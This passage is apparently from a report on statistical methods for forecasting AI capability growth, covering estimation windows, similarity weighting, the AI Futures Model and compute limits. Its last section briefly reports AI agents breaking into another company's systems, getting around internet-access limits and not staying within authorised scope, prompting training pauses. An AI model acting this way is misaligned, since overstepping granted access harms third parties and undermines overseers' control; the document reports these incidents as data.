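Results on real economic data are similar. Pesaran and colleagues used the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates to forecast GDP growth in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009. Forecasts that relied on estimated break dates did poorly, while robust weights improved the most on equal weights. In *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, Hassler and Pohle (2019) backtested forecasts of inflation and financial market volatility. A rolling window of medium length performed best, which they attribute to a balance between estimation error and gradual change.

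Newer methods use the data to choose the window each time. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) proposes using the longest window whose estimate does not fit the recent data significantly worse than the estimates from shorter windows. This method reacted faster than fixed windows to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) proposes using the window that minimises an estimate of the forecast error, and reports large gains in simulations. Financial forecasters can compare windows on thousands of daily prices, but the ECI frontier had only 17 records in four years, so a method that chooses its window from past errors would mostly respond to noise.

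For the same reason, a simple average of forecasts often beats an average with estimated weights. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, review many cases in which errors in estimating the "optimal" weights reduced accuracy more than the weighting improved it. After a shift, the old data may also be a poor guide to which forecast deserves more weight. But they warn that the simple average is not robust to bad forecasts. If one forecast of growth is right and another is 7.2 points too low, their average is 3.6 points too low, so averaging makes sense only when the forecaster can't tell which one is right.

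The earlier ECI trials fit this pattern, since the midpoint between long-run growth and the past year's growth, a crude form of window averaging, gave better forecasts than either alone. With fixed rates in the same five trials, the old rate of 8.3 points a year misses by an average of 2.0 points, while the new rate of 15.5 and the weighted rate of 13.5 both miss by about 0.8. This comparison favors the new and weighted rates because Epoch AI estimated the new rate partly from scores used to check forecasts in the first three trials. Still, it suggests that moderate weighting loses little accuracy even when the shift lasts.

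### Whether to use only post-2024 data

A short window can also leave out events that will recur. In May 2023, the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked Huw Pill, chief economist of the Bank of England, why a bank more than 300 years old considered only the last 30 years when it judged the risks to inflation. As Pesaran and Smith (2024) recount in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, Pill replied that monetary policy had worked differently in earlier periods of high inflation. That was a reasonable argument for the short window, but those 30 years, up to 2019, had no large shocks like the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022, the Bank forecast inflation of 5.5% for early 2023, but it was 10.2%.

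The dispute about AI has the same structure. One side argues that only the period since 2024 resembles the present. The other replies that this period includes an unusual gain and no slowdown, so a forecast based on it alone will fail to predict the slowdown when it comes.

#### The case for the post-2024 rate

The speed-up appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons, and it has lasted. By October 2026, the forecaster in the example would have ten quarters of new data instead of four. Even with the cautious σ of 10, the new data would get a weight of 0.87, and the forecast would be 14.5 points a year. There is therefore almost no statistical reason left to keep the old data.

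Developers have also changed how they build frontier models. Older models improved mainly through larger training runs on text. Reasoning models, which developers also train extensively with reinforcement learning, have set most records since late 2024. If developers build the next models this way too, growth from before 2024 is weak evidence about future growth, even if there are many observations of it.

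#### The case for a one-off gain

Those who expect a slowdown accept that progress sped up but attribute the speedup to a cause that can't continue. Reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute at first, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total.

If reinforcement learning rises from 1% of training compute to 50%, the compute used for it grows 50-fold on top of the growth in total compute. At a normal rate of fourfold a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 2.8 years. Developers can get this extra growth quickly or slowly, but only once. The true shares are mostly secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the gain remains.

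In this account, the frontier keeps the level it has gained, and only its growth rate returns to normal. If time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and every seven months after that, they remain about ten times as long as if they had doubled every seven months throughout. The right forecast under this view is therefore an intercept correction, which applies the old growth rate from today's score instead of returning to the old trend line. From GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, this gives 186 for the end of 2028, compared with 203 at 15.5 points a year.

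The argument has two weak points. First, developers achieved the speed-up without increasing their total compute faster than before, which suggests that progress depends less on compute than the argument assumes. Second, reinforcement learning may not be the last gain of its kind. The larger training run behind Claude Mythos Preview, which Ord also treats as a one-off, came about a year and a half after the first reasoning models. If one-off gains keep arriving, they add up to a steady trend, and a window covering several of them gives the right average rate, but two gains are too few to show how regularly they arrive.

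#### The evidence from 2026

One version of the slowdown argument, made in early 2026, was that growth would begin to slow that year and return fully to its old rate in 2027. The ECI doesn't show this so far. The frontier rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 167 in September 2026, a rate of 16.3 points a year. Projecting from the December score would have given 161.1 for September at the old rate, 164.9 at the weighted rate of 13.5, and 166.4 at the post-2024 rate.

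Growth did slow within those nine months, from 18 points a year before GPT-5.5 Pro to 14.5 afterwards. Revisions and measurement error could easily produce that difference. A full return to the old rate in April would have produced a September score of 164.7, 2.3 points below the actual score, so an abrupt slowdown in the spring is unlikely. A gradual slowdown that began in the summer would be almost impossible to detect.

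METR's time horizons also count against an early slowdown, but they can't show what happened to the growth rate after February. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes, or about 256 after the largest reduction that its March correction made. Doubling every seven months from there gives 6.5 to 8.1 hours for the end of March 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and the bottom of its interval is 8.5 hours, still above that range. But Opus 4.5's value is uncertain too, and the same Mythos estimate fits every proposed growth rate when the forecast starts from Opus 4.6.

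The best evidence for a slowdown comes from practical work. The 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's own research tasks has grown slowly, though a changing mix of tasks could also explain this. If reliability is in fact improving more slowly, that is a much stronger reason to lower a forecast of dependable research work than to lower a forecast of the ECI.

The dispute matters little for a forecast of the ECI over the next six months. If growth returned to the old rate immediately, the score would be at most 3.6 points lower than the post-2024 rate implies, and a later return would have a smaller effect. By the end of 2028, the gap could be 17 points. A forecaster who gives an immediate and lasting slowdown a 30% chance would expect average growth of 0.7 · 15.5 + 0.3 · 8.3, or 13.3 points a year. That is almost the same as the weighted forecast for April 2025, but the discount in that forecast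 allowed for noise in four quarters of data and would have shrunk as more quarters arrived. The 30% is a judgement about what happens when reinforcement learning can no longer outgrow total compute, and data from before that point can't settle it.

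## Giving more weight to past periods like the present

*Similarity weighting* gives past periods more weight in a forecast the more they resemble the present, regardless of their age. The weights in the previous section all depend on an observation's date, but the latest data may not be the most relevant when old conditions return. For example, an economist forecasting in a recession may learn more from the last recession, ten years ago, than from last year's boom.

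### How similarity weighting works

The forecaster first chooses a few variables that describe each period, such as interest rates and unemployment for an economy. The next step is to measure how far each past period is from today:

d_i² = Σ_j ((z_ij − z_0j) / s_j)²

Here z_ij is variable j in period i, z_0j is its value today, and s_j is its standard deviation, which puts variables with different units on one scale. A *kernel*, a function that falls as the distance grows, then turns each distance into a weight. A common choice is the bell curve:

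w_i = exp(−d_i² / (2h²))

The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally, the forecaster takes the weighted average of the past outcomes, as Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2011), in *A similarity-based approach to prediction*, describe:

ŷ = Σ w_i · y_i / Σ w_i

The same weights can go into a regression instead of an average.

Unequal weights waste some of the data. If the outcomes contain independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². Equal weights on n observations would give σ²/n, so the *effective number of observations* is

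n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In this invented example, a forecaster has five past years of data and describes each year by how much spending on AI training grew. Spending is now growing by 100% a year, and h is 30 percentage points. We can leave out s_j because there is only one variable.

| Growth in spending | Capability gain, points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 9 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 11 | 1.00 |
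| 130% | 10 | 0.61 |
| 190% | 24 | 0.01 |

The simple average of the gains is 12 points, but the weighted average is 10, because the year with the largest gain is so unlike the present that it gets little weight. The effective number of observations is 3.2. Halving the bandwidth reduces it to 1.6 and changes the forecast to 10.7, which mostly reflects the gain in the most similar year. With a very wide bandwidth, the effective number rises to five and the forecast to 12. A narrow bandwidth therefore reduces bias but increases variance, as a short estimation window does.

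### Results on US economic data

In *A Similarity-Based Approach for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Marcellino, Kapetanios and Dendramis (2020) tested the method on 14 monthly US series, including employment, inflation and interest rates. Using data from 1961 onward, they forecast each month from 1980 to April 2017 from earlier observations only. They described each month by a single variable, which could be the recent change in the series itself, the oil price, housing starts or the Federal Reserve's interest rate. If that variable is the date, the method is the same as weighting by recency.

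A similarity method had the lowest average squared error for 10 of the 14 series, but the gains were mostly small. The best similarity forecasts differed significantly from a benchmark that uses only the series' last value in just five cases overall and one during recessions. For employment, the best similarity forecast had 30% less squared error than the benchmark, but so did an ordinary regression on more past values. When Marcellino and colleagues also let the models use their own past forecast errors, the number of significant differences rose to nine, both overall and in recessions.

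These results probably overstate the method's accuracy. The comparison includes about 40 similarity variants and picks the best one for each series after the fact, whereas a forecaster has to choose in advance. The choice can greatly affect accuracy. For the three-month Treasury bill rate, six variants used the same describing variable and differed only in how they set the bandwidth, yet their squared errors ranged from 0.97 to 2.87 times the benchmark's.

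Even a long series may not contain enough information to set the bandwidth well. In one simulation, Marcellino and colleagues generated 1,000 observations in which each value depended on similar past values. Forecasts that used the correct bandwidth had 26% less squared error than the benchmark, but those that used a bandwidth estimated from recent errors had only 6% to 11% less.

Another version compares whole stretches of data instead of single months. Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2017), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in Times of Crises*, divide a series into blocks and forecast from the blocks most similar to the latest one. They report that this method did particularly well during the 2007–2009 recession.

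### Using 2008 to forecast 2020

The pandemic was a harder test because no earlier period resembled it closely. *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery* (Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic, 2020) treats the financial crisis as the closest match. Industrial production fell by 4.4% in September 2008 and 5.5% in March 2020, and measures of uncertainty rose sharply both times. But the causes differed, and the pandemic hit services much harder.

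Foroni and colleagues used the monthly data available at the end of April 2020 to nowcast US GDP growth in the first quarter and forecast it up to the end of 2022. They used 11 statistical models with each of six monthly indicators, and tried two ways of using the 2008 financial crisis to improve their forecasts. One was an intercept correction, which added to each forecast the error the same model had made at the same point in that crisis. The other was an all-or-nothing form of similarity weighting, which estimated the models only on data from around the crisis.

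The table gives the average nowcast for each indicator. The first official figure for growth in the first quarter of 2020 was −4.8% at an annual rate.

| Indicator | Unadjusted | Corrected with 2008 errors | Estimated on 2008–2011 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3% | −0.5% | −4.2% |
| Employment | 2.0% | 0.9% | −0.6% |
| Credit spread | −0.4% | −2.9% | 1.2% |
| Stock market volatility | −0.3% | −4.7% | −7.6% |
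| Business survey | 2.1% | −1.5% | −0.7% |
| Financial conditions | 3.0% | −0.9% | −0.6% |
| Average miss, in points | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Both methods made the nowcasts more accurate on average, but each made one nowcast worse. With industrial production, the intercept correction moved the nowcast in the wrong direction because the models had been too pessimistic about the third quarter of 2008. The 15 quarters from 2008 to 2011 used for the similarity estimates were too few to estimate the models for longer horizons, so for those horizons Foroni and colleagues used data from 2002 to 2013, which include several years of normal growth.

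The 2008 crisis was a fairly good guide to how badly the models would miss the collapse in GDP, but a poor guide to the recovery. Most of the unadjusted models that used industrial production predicted that GDP would return to its pre-pandemic level during 2021. After the intercept correction, their average forecast put GDP below that level even at the end of 2022, because the recovery from the financial crisis had been slow. Data in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (Schorfheide and Song, 2021) show that GDP had recovered by mid-2021.

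The correction also made the forecasts more alike. A single common factor explained 65% of the variation across models and indicators before the correction and more than 94% after it. Foroni and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the forecasts agreed partly because they were all corrected using the same crisis. Someone forecasting AI progress who adjusts several models using the same past period should not treat the models' agreement as independent confirmation.

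### What to do with the extreme months

Economists also had to decide how much weight to give the extreme months of 2020 in later forecasts. This matters for vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict each of several economic series from the past values of all of them. The US unemployment rate rose by about 10 percentage points in April 2020, and a few observations like that can distort all of a model's estimates.

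Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep these months but assume that their shocks had a larger variance:

y_t = prediction from past values + s_t · ε_t

where ε_t is a shock of normal size and s_t is one before March 2020. They estimated s_t at about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. In a regression, an observation with s times the usual standard deviation gets 1/s² of the usual weight, so April 2020 counts about 1/4,900 as much as a normal month. The estimated relationships were therefore almost the same as without the three months. Treating them as normal data instead produced nonsensical results.

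Schorfheide and Song used a simpler method, leaving out the extreme months. They estimated a model of 11 US series on data from 1964 to January 2020 and published new forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. The first forecasts were poor. In April the model predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter, but it fell by 9.4%. In May, starting from the April data, the model predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021, because shocks in earlier decades had lasted a long time. From July, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving out March to June 2020 and using all later data.

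Lenza and Primiceri agree with Schorfheide and Song that the extreme months should hardly affect the estimated relationships, but the two pairs disagree about the prediction intervals. Lenza and Primiceri warned in 2020 that a forecaster who drops these months "vastly underestimates uncertainty", because large shocks may continue. When Schorfheide and Song applied the variance method to their own model, the central forecasts were similar, but the intervals later proved unreasonably wide.

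Much of this disagreement comes from when the papers were written. Lenza and Primiceri had data only up to May 2020, so they had to assume how quickly the extra variance would fade. Their central assumption was 20% a month, which would leave s_t at about 6 in November 2020 and 2.3 in May 2021. That was a sensible precaution in the summer of 2020, but the economy calmed down sooner than they assumed. The journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), says only that dropping the months "may underestimate uncertainty". But Schorfheide and Song's intervals were sometimes too narrow. For example, unemployment fell faster than their 90% interval from July 2020 allowed.

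*Pandemic Priors* takes a position between the two. It uses the data to choose how much of the information from the extreme months to ignore. In its empirical example, the best choice was to ignore most of it, but not all.

An AI forecaster faces a similar choice with Claude Mythos Preview if its unusually large training run caused a one-off jump in capability. Giving that model less weight would keep the jump from inflating the estimated growth rate. But the prediction interval should still allow for another such jump, because developers can do another training run that large.

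### Possible analogues for AI

#### Reasoning models

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is the most obvious precedent for a new shift in AI progress, because it involved the same companies and measures, and forecasters know how the trend changed. ECI growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year. If another shift added the same number of points per year, growth would rise to about 23. If it multiplied growth by the same factor, growth would rise to about 29. The 2024 shift fits both rules equally well, so forecasters would need to see at least one more shift to choose between them.

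METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's speed-up is almost the same as the ratio from 2024. It is not good evidence for the second rule, though, because it describes only one company, and the industry's public frontier has not shown such a change.

#### Earlier changes in training compute

AI also went through a shift around 2010, when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every 20 months before then and about every six months afterwards. This is a second shift that forecasters can use, but it was in an input rather than in capabilities. METR's series starts in 2019 and Epoch AI's extended ECI in 2022, so neither records how capabilities responded. The shift is useful for forecasting how long a change in the growth of compute can last, which in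 this case was more than a decade, but much less useful for forecasting how many ECI points a change in compute produces.

#### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for analogues in the history of other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends, such as the length of the longest bridge, and measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly represented more than a century of progress, and five more clearly represented between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, counts 53 smaller or less certain jumps in addition to the ten large ones. One large jump was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which raised the speed at which a military payload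 could cross the ocean to 106 knots. AI Impacts estimates that this gain was equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The 37 trends are not a random sample. According to *A prior for technological discontinuities*, AI Impacts began with technologies that someone had suggested might contain a jump. It dropped weak candidates after a brief check, collected data on the rest and kept jumps worth more than ten years of progress. The large, certain cases also had to pass a test of whether the result depended on the method. This kind of search is good for finding examples, but it exaggerates how common jumps are. The same post uses a different list of 50 technologies, 12 of which had a big jump, and guesses that a closer look would confirm about four of those jumps as large and certain.

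These jumps are also much larger than any in the recent AI record. The 4.7-point jump between the separate ECI lines before and after September 2024 equals about seven months of progress at the earlier rate. Ten years at that rate would be 83 points, twice the frontier's gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Part of the difference comes from measuring jumps in years of earlier progress, because even a modest gain equals centuries when earlier progress was very slow. The survey counts large jumps in level rather than changes in slope, so it can help forecast whether AI will make an enormous leap but is little help in forecasting whether growth will double or return to its old rate.

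### Why similarity weighting suits AI poorly

Similarity weighting has an advantage over recency weighting when old conditions return, as recessions do. The main way of improving AI models has changed, but it has never changed back to an earlier one. If a forecaster describes each period by whether reasoning models set the records, the similar periods are the recent ones, so the weights reproduce the post-2024 window and the method adds nothing. Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models does much the same thing, with a weight of one for reasoning models and zero for all others.

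In February 2026, a forecaster posted a time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that used a milder version of this weighting, with up to twice as much weight on the strongest of eight earlier models as on the weakest. If the weights rose evenly from one to two, the effective number of observations was 7.6, close to the eight that equal weights would give.

The effective number can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The ECI's 13 records by reasoning models, for instance, are far from independent. If we count each regime as one observation, there are only two observations, so n_eff can't exceed two whatever weights the forecaster chooses. A forecaster predicting the effects of a new shift has only one earlier shift with good capability data to learn from.

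With so few periods, the forecast can depend on which variable the forecaster uses to describe them. Suppose a forecaster expects that compute for reinforcement learning will soon be unable to grow faster than total compute. If the variable is the training method, the coming years resemble 2024–2026, and the forecast is 15.5 points a year. If it is how fast developers can increase compute for their main method relative to total compute, the coming years may look more like the period before 2024, and the forecast is 8.3. Weighting both variables equally might give the midpoint, 11.9, but that would be a compromise between two arguments, not a result from the data. Economists can test which variables would have worked in earlier decades, but AI forecasters already know how both periods turned out when they choose the variables, and they have no third period for a backtest.

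AI-assisted research creates a further problem because it may have no precedent. The formula still produces a forecast, since it uses only the relative sizes of the weights. Suppose the two nearest past periods are four and five bandwidths from the present. Both are very unlike the present, with weights of about 0.0003 and 0.000004. But after dividing by the total, the nearer period gets 99% of the weight, so the forecast is based almost entirely on that period. A forecaster should therefore check the raw distances as well as the final weights, and treat the result as an extrapolation when even the nearest period is far away.

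### What a weak analogue can still do

Defenders of historical analogues can argue that an imperfect comparison is better than none. The financial crisis had a different cause from the pandemic, yet giving it more weight reduced the average error in the nowcasts by more than two points. An analogue can also provide a starting probability, so the rarer an outcome has been in similar cases, the stronger the evidence a forecaster needs to predict it.

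The AI Impacts survey can provide such a starting point. If we assume that its 37 trends cover an average of 100 years each, the 63 jumps occurred in 3,700 years of data, or at a rate of 1.7% per trend per year. The rate is this low even though the survey looked for technologies that seemed likely to have had jumps. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 2% chance of a jump worth at least ten years of progress in the coming year, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the jump is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1 to 49 to 10 to 49, which is a probability of 17%. Without the starting probability, the forecaster might have treated the same evidence as near proof.

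But the result depends heavily on which technologies the forecaster considers comparable. Someone who believes that AI is unusually prone to jumps, for instance because it can speed up its own development, might start at 10% instead, and the same evidence would then give a probability of 53%. Historical jumps in ships and bridges can't show which starting point is right, because none of those technologies helped with the research needed to improve them.

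## Causal models and expert judgement

Forecasters who don't trust any fitted trend line and have no good precedent can model the causes of progress or ask people for their judgement. Most do both, because a causal model of AI research requires unmeasured numbers that someone has to guess.

### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed public model comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Its AI Futures Model forecasts the dates of several milestones:

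- *Automated Coder*: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model's central quantity is *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A new method that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute counts as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The forecaster enters projections for compute and for the number of human researchers. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and later helps to choose which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. This speeds up research, so algorithms improve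 faster and effective compute grows faster still.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a delay to this loop. A better algorithm doesn't improve capability until a company trains a model with it, so the August version simulates the training run. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

#### Three anchors

The model also requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Nobody has built one, so the group extrapolates three other measures to the level it thinks an Automated Coder would have.

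The first version used METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo set the requirement at an 80% horizon of one year of work, but it is unclear whether any particular horizon is enough. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling is easier than the last. Suppose the 80% horizon is three hours, a working year has 2,000 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If the doubling time stays constant, frontier models would reach a one-year horizon in about 38 months. They would take about 25 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and about 58 months if each took 10% more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the corresponding setting in the AI Futures Model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That model has 33 parameters, and METR's alternative has eight.

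The second anchor is the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The group guesses how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

The group gives the most weight to the third anchor, *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of one means that AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus one. If that quantity doubles every d months, the time until the uplift rises from U₀ to U₁ is

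d · log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The first row of the table uses these values, and each of the other rows changes one of them. All rows start from mid-August 2026.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
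| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |

The present uplift matters most, and the evidence on it is poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4. The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from staff surveys and includes a correction for Claude Mythos Preview being ahead of the long-term trend.

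A reader's comment on the August post points out that a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without people. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and only people can do the rest. The work then takes a twentieth of the time, so the uplift is 20, but a company that fired its engineers would produce nothing. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI can eventually do every coding task. That may well be true, but the uplift data don't establish it.

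All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the anchors share the same projection of effective compute and the same few people chose the parameters. The AI Futures Project says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but may have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set its parameters.

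The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. Halstead cuts the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### How the forecasts changed in 2026

When the group released the model at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 they had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New models had stayed on the fast trend, and Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the required time horizon from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, this alone brings his date forward by about six months. Both forecasters also shortened their estimates of the doubling time, partly because METR had changed its task suite, so some of the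 revision came from a change in measurement.

The August update brought the dates forward only slightly. Then METR published its estimates for Anthropic. A doubled pace, with AI responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, implies that AI was multiplying the pace by roughly 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probability of a factor that high in November was below 4% in even the most aggressive August forecast. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. On November 10, all the forecasters in the group said one would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

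To include the new evidence, they kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave a later date, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in histories that met both conditions than in a typical history that met only the November one. Simpler extrapolations, most of which leave out any further speed-up from automation, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

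Filtering works well if the model is right and an outcome it rated as unlikely has occurred. But an observation to which the model gave a very low probability is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model, which gave the observation a 4% chance, and that some better model would have given it a 30% chance. The relative weights of the two models are now 0.9 · 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.03, so confidence in the original model falls to 55%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Their input is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3.

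Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that many of the November revisions corrected earlier failures to take the companies' own statements seriously. If so, the size of the revisions reflects the forecasters' earlier mistakes more than how much AI changed that autumn. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the people who issued the most alarmed warnings belong to a small community, so several of them changing their views after one report is not much stronger evidence than one of them doing so.

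### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without setting off endless acceleration, because each further improvement may be harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the condition for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. It uses *elasticities*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

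r · ε₁ · ε₂ > 1

where r is the eventual percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, ε₁ is the response of research effort to AI capability, and ε₂ is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The product describes one trip around the loop. If a 1% gain in efficiency leads, by way of better AI and more research, to a further gain of more than 1%, each round is bigger than the last.

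Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from past growth. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measure capability as the exponential of the ECI, so ε₁ is the proportional gain in research effort per ECI point. On that scale ε₂ is about 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

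For the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which brought little or no measurable speed-up in early 2025, with a model 16 ECI points higher. If the staff-reported fourfold uplift is right, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 0.087 (9%). The strength of the loop is then 6.5 · 0.087 = 0.56, a little over half of the 1 required for it to sustain itself. Even at that strength, a one-off 1% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by 1%, which raises effort by another 0.56%, then 0.31% and so on, for a total gain of about 2.3%.

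The paper cites several estimates of algorithmic progress. If research inputs keep tripling, the threshold, and therefore the conclusion, depends on which estimate is used.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, the 9% gain per point already exceeds the threshold. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and labour is only one part of research effort. A twofold uplift would mean a gain of only 4% per point. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over 16 points may understate its current value. The calibration supports their cautious view that the loop was probably too weak at the time to sustain acceleration, but it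 can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Even a strong feedback loop may speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training has two stages that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage 100 times as efficient reduces total compute from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency only about doubles. AI could also become much better at tasks that a computer can check, including parts of AI research, without improving as fast at most other work. The ECI would then rise faster than AI's economic usefulness.

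*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between a gain in capability and its effect on research, along with the increasing difficulty of further progress. If each round of feedback multiplies the pace of progress by 1.2, the pace roughly doubles in a year when a round takes three months, but rises by only 20% when a round takes a year.

### Limits on compute

The main argument for a slowdown is that compute cannot keep growing at its past rate. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the logarithm of the time horizon rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, slowing compute growth from 4.5-fold to twofold a year would lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from 131 days to 284. A lack of money, a lack of electricity or political opposition could each slow compute growth. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least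 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Better algorithms might not make up for this, because many of them pay off only at large scale. An appendix to the paper gives an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so AI that produces ten times as many ideas may just create a longer queue of untested ones. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar case that friction grows as companies add more agents and compute, and expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential.

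But better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, and companies can move compute between uses. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so the best evidence may be secret.

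The AI Futures Model assumes that compute and researcher numbers will grow more slowly in later years. If AI automates research before then, the slowdown hardly affects the forecast date. If it doesn't, each further step takes longer, which is why these forecasts have a long tail of late dates. A forecast from a fitted line doesn't have this tail unless the forecaster adds one.

### How to enter a known pause

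A forecaster sometimes knows exactly why a trend may have changed. George Box and George Tiao introduced a way to include such events in 1975, called *intervention analysis*, which adds a term for the event instead of letting it distort the fitted trend. For a pause in training, one version is

y(t) = a + b · (t − L(t))

where L(t) is the working time lost up to date t. Each pause adds its length multiplied by the share of progress it stopped.

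OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a test case. In August, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

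If the August pause stopped half of the company's progress for two weeks, L is one week, which is a loss of 0.3 ECI points at 15 points a year. No test could detect a loss that small in the ECI. A complete six-week stop would reduce the score by 1.7 points, which is still about the size of an ordinary revision to a score.

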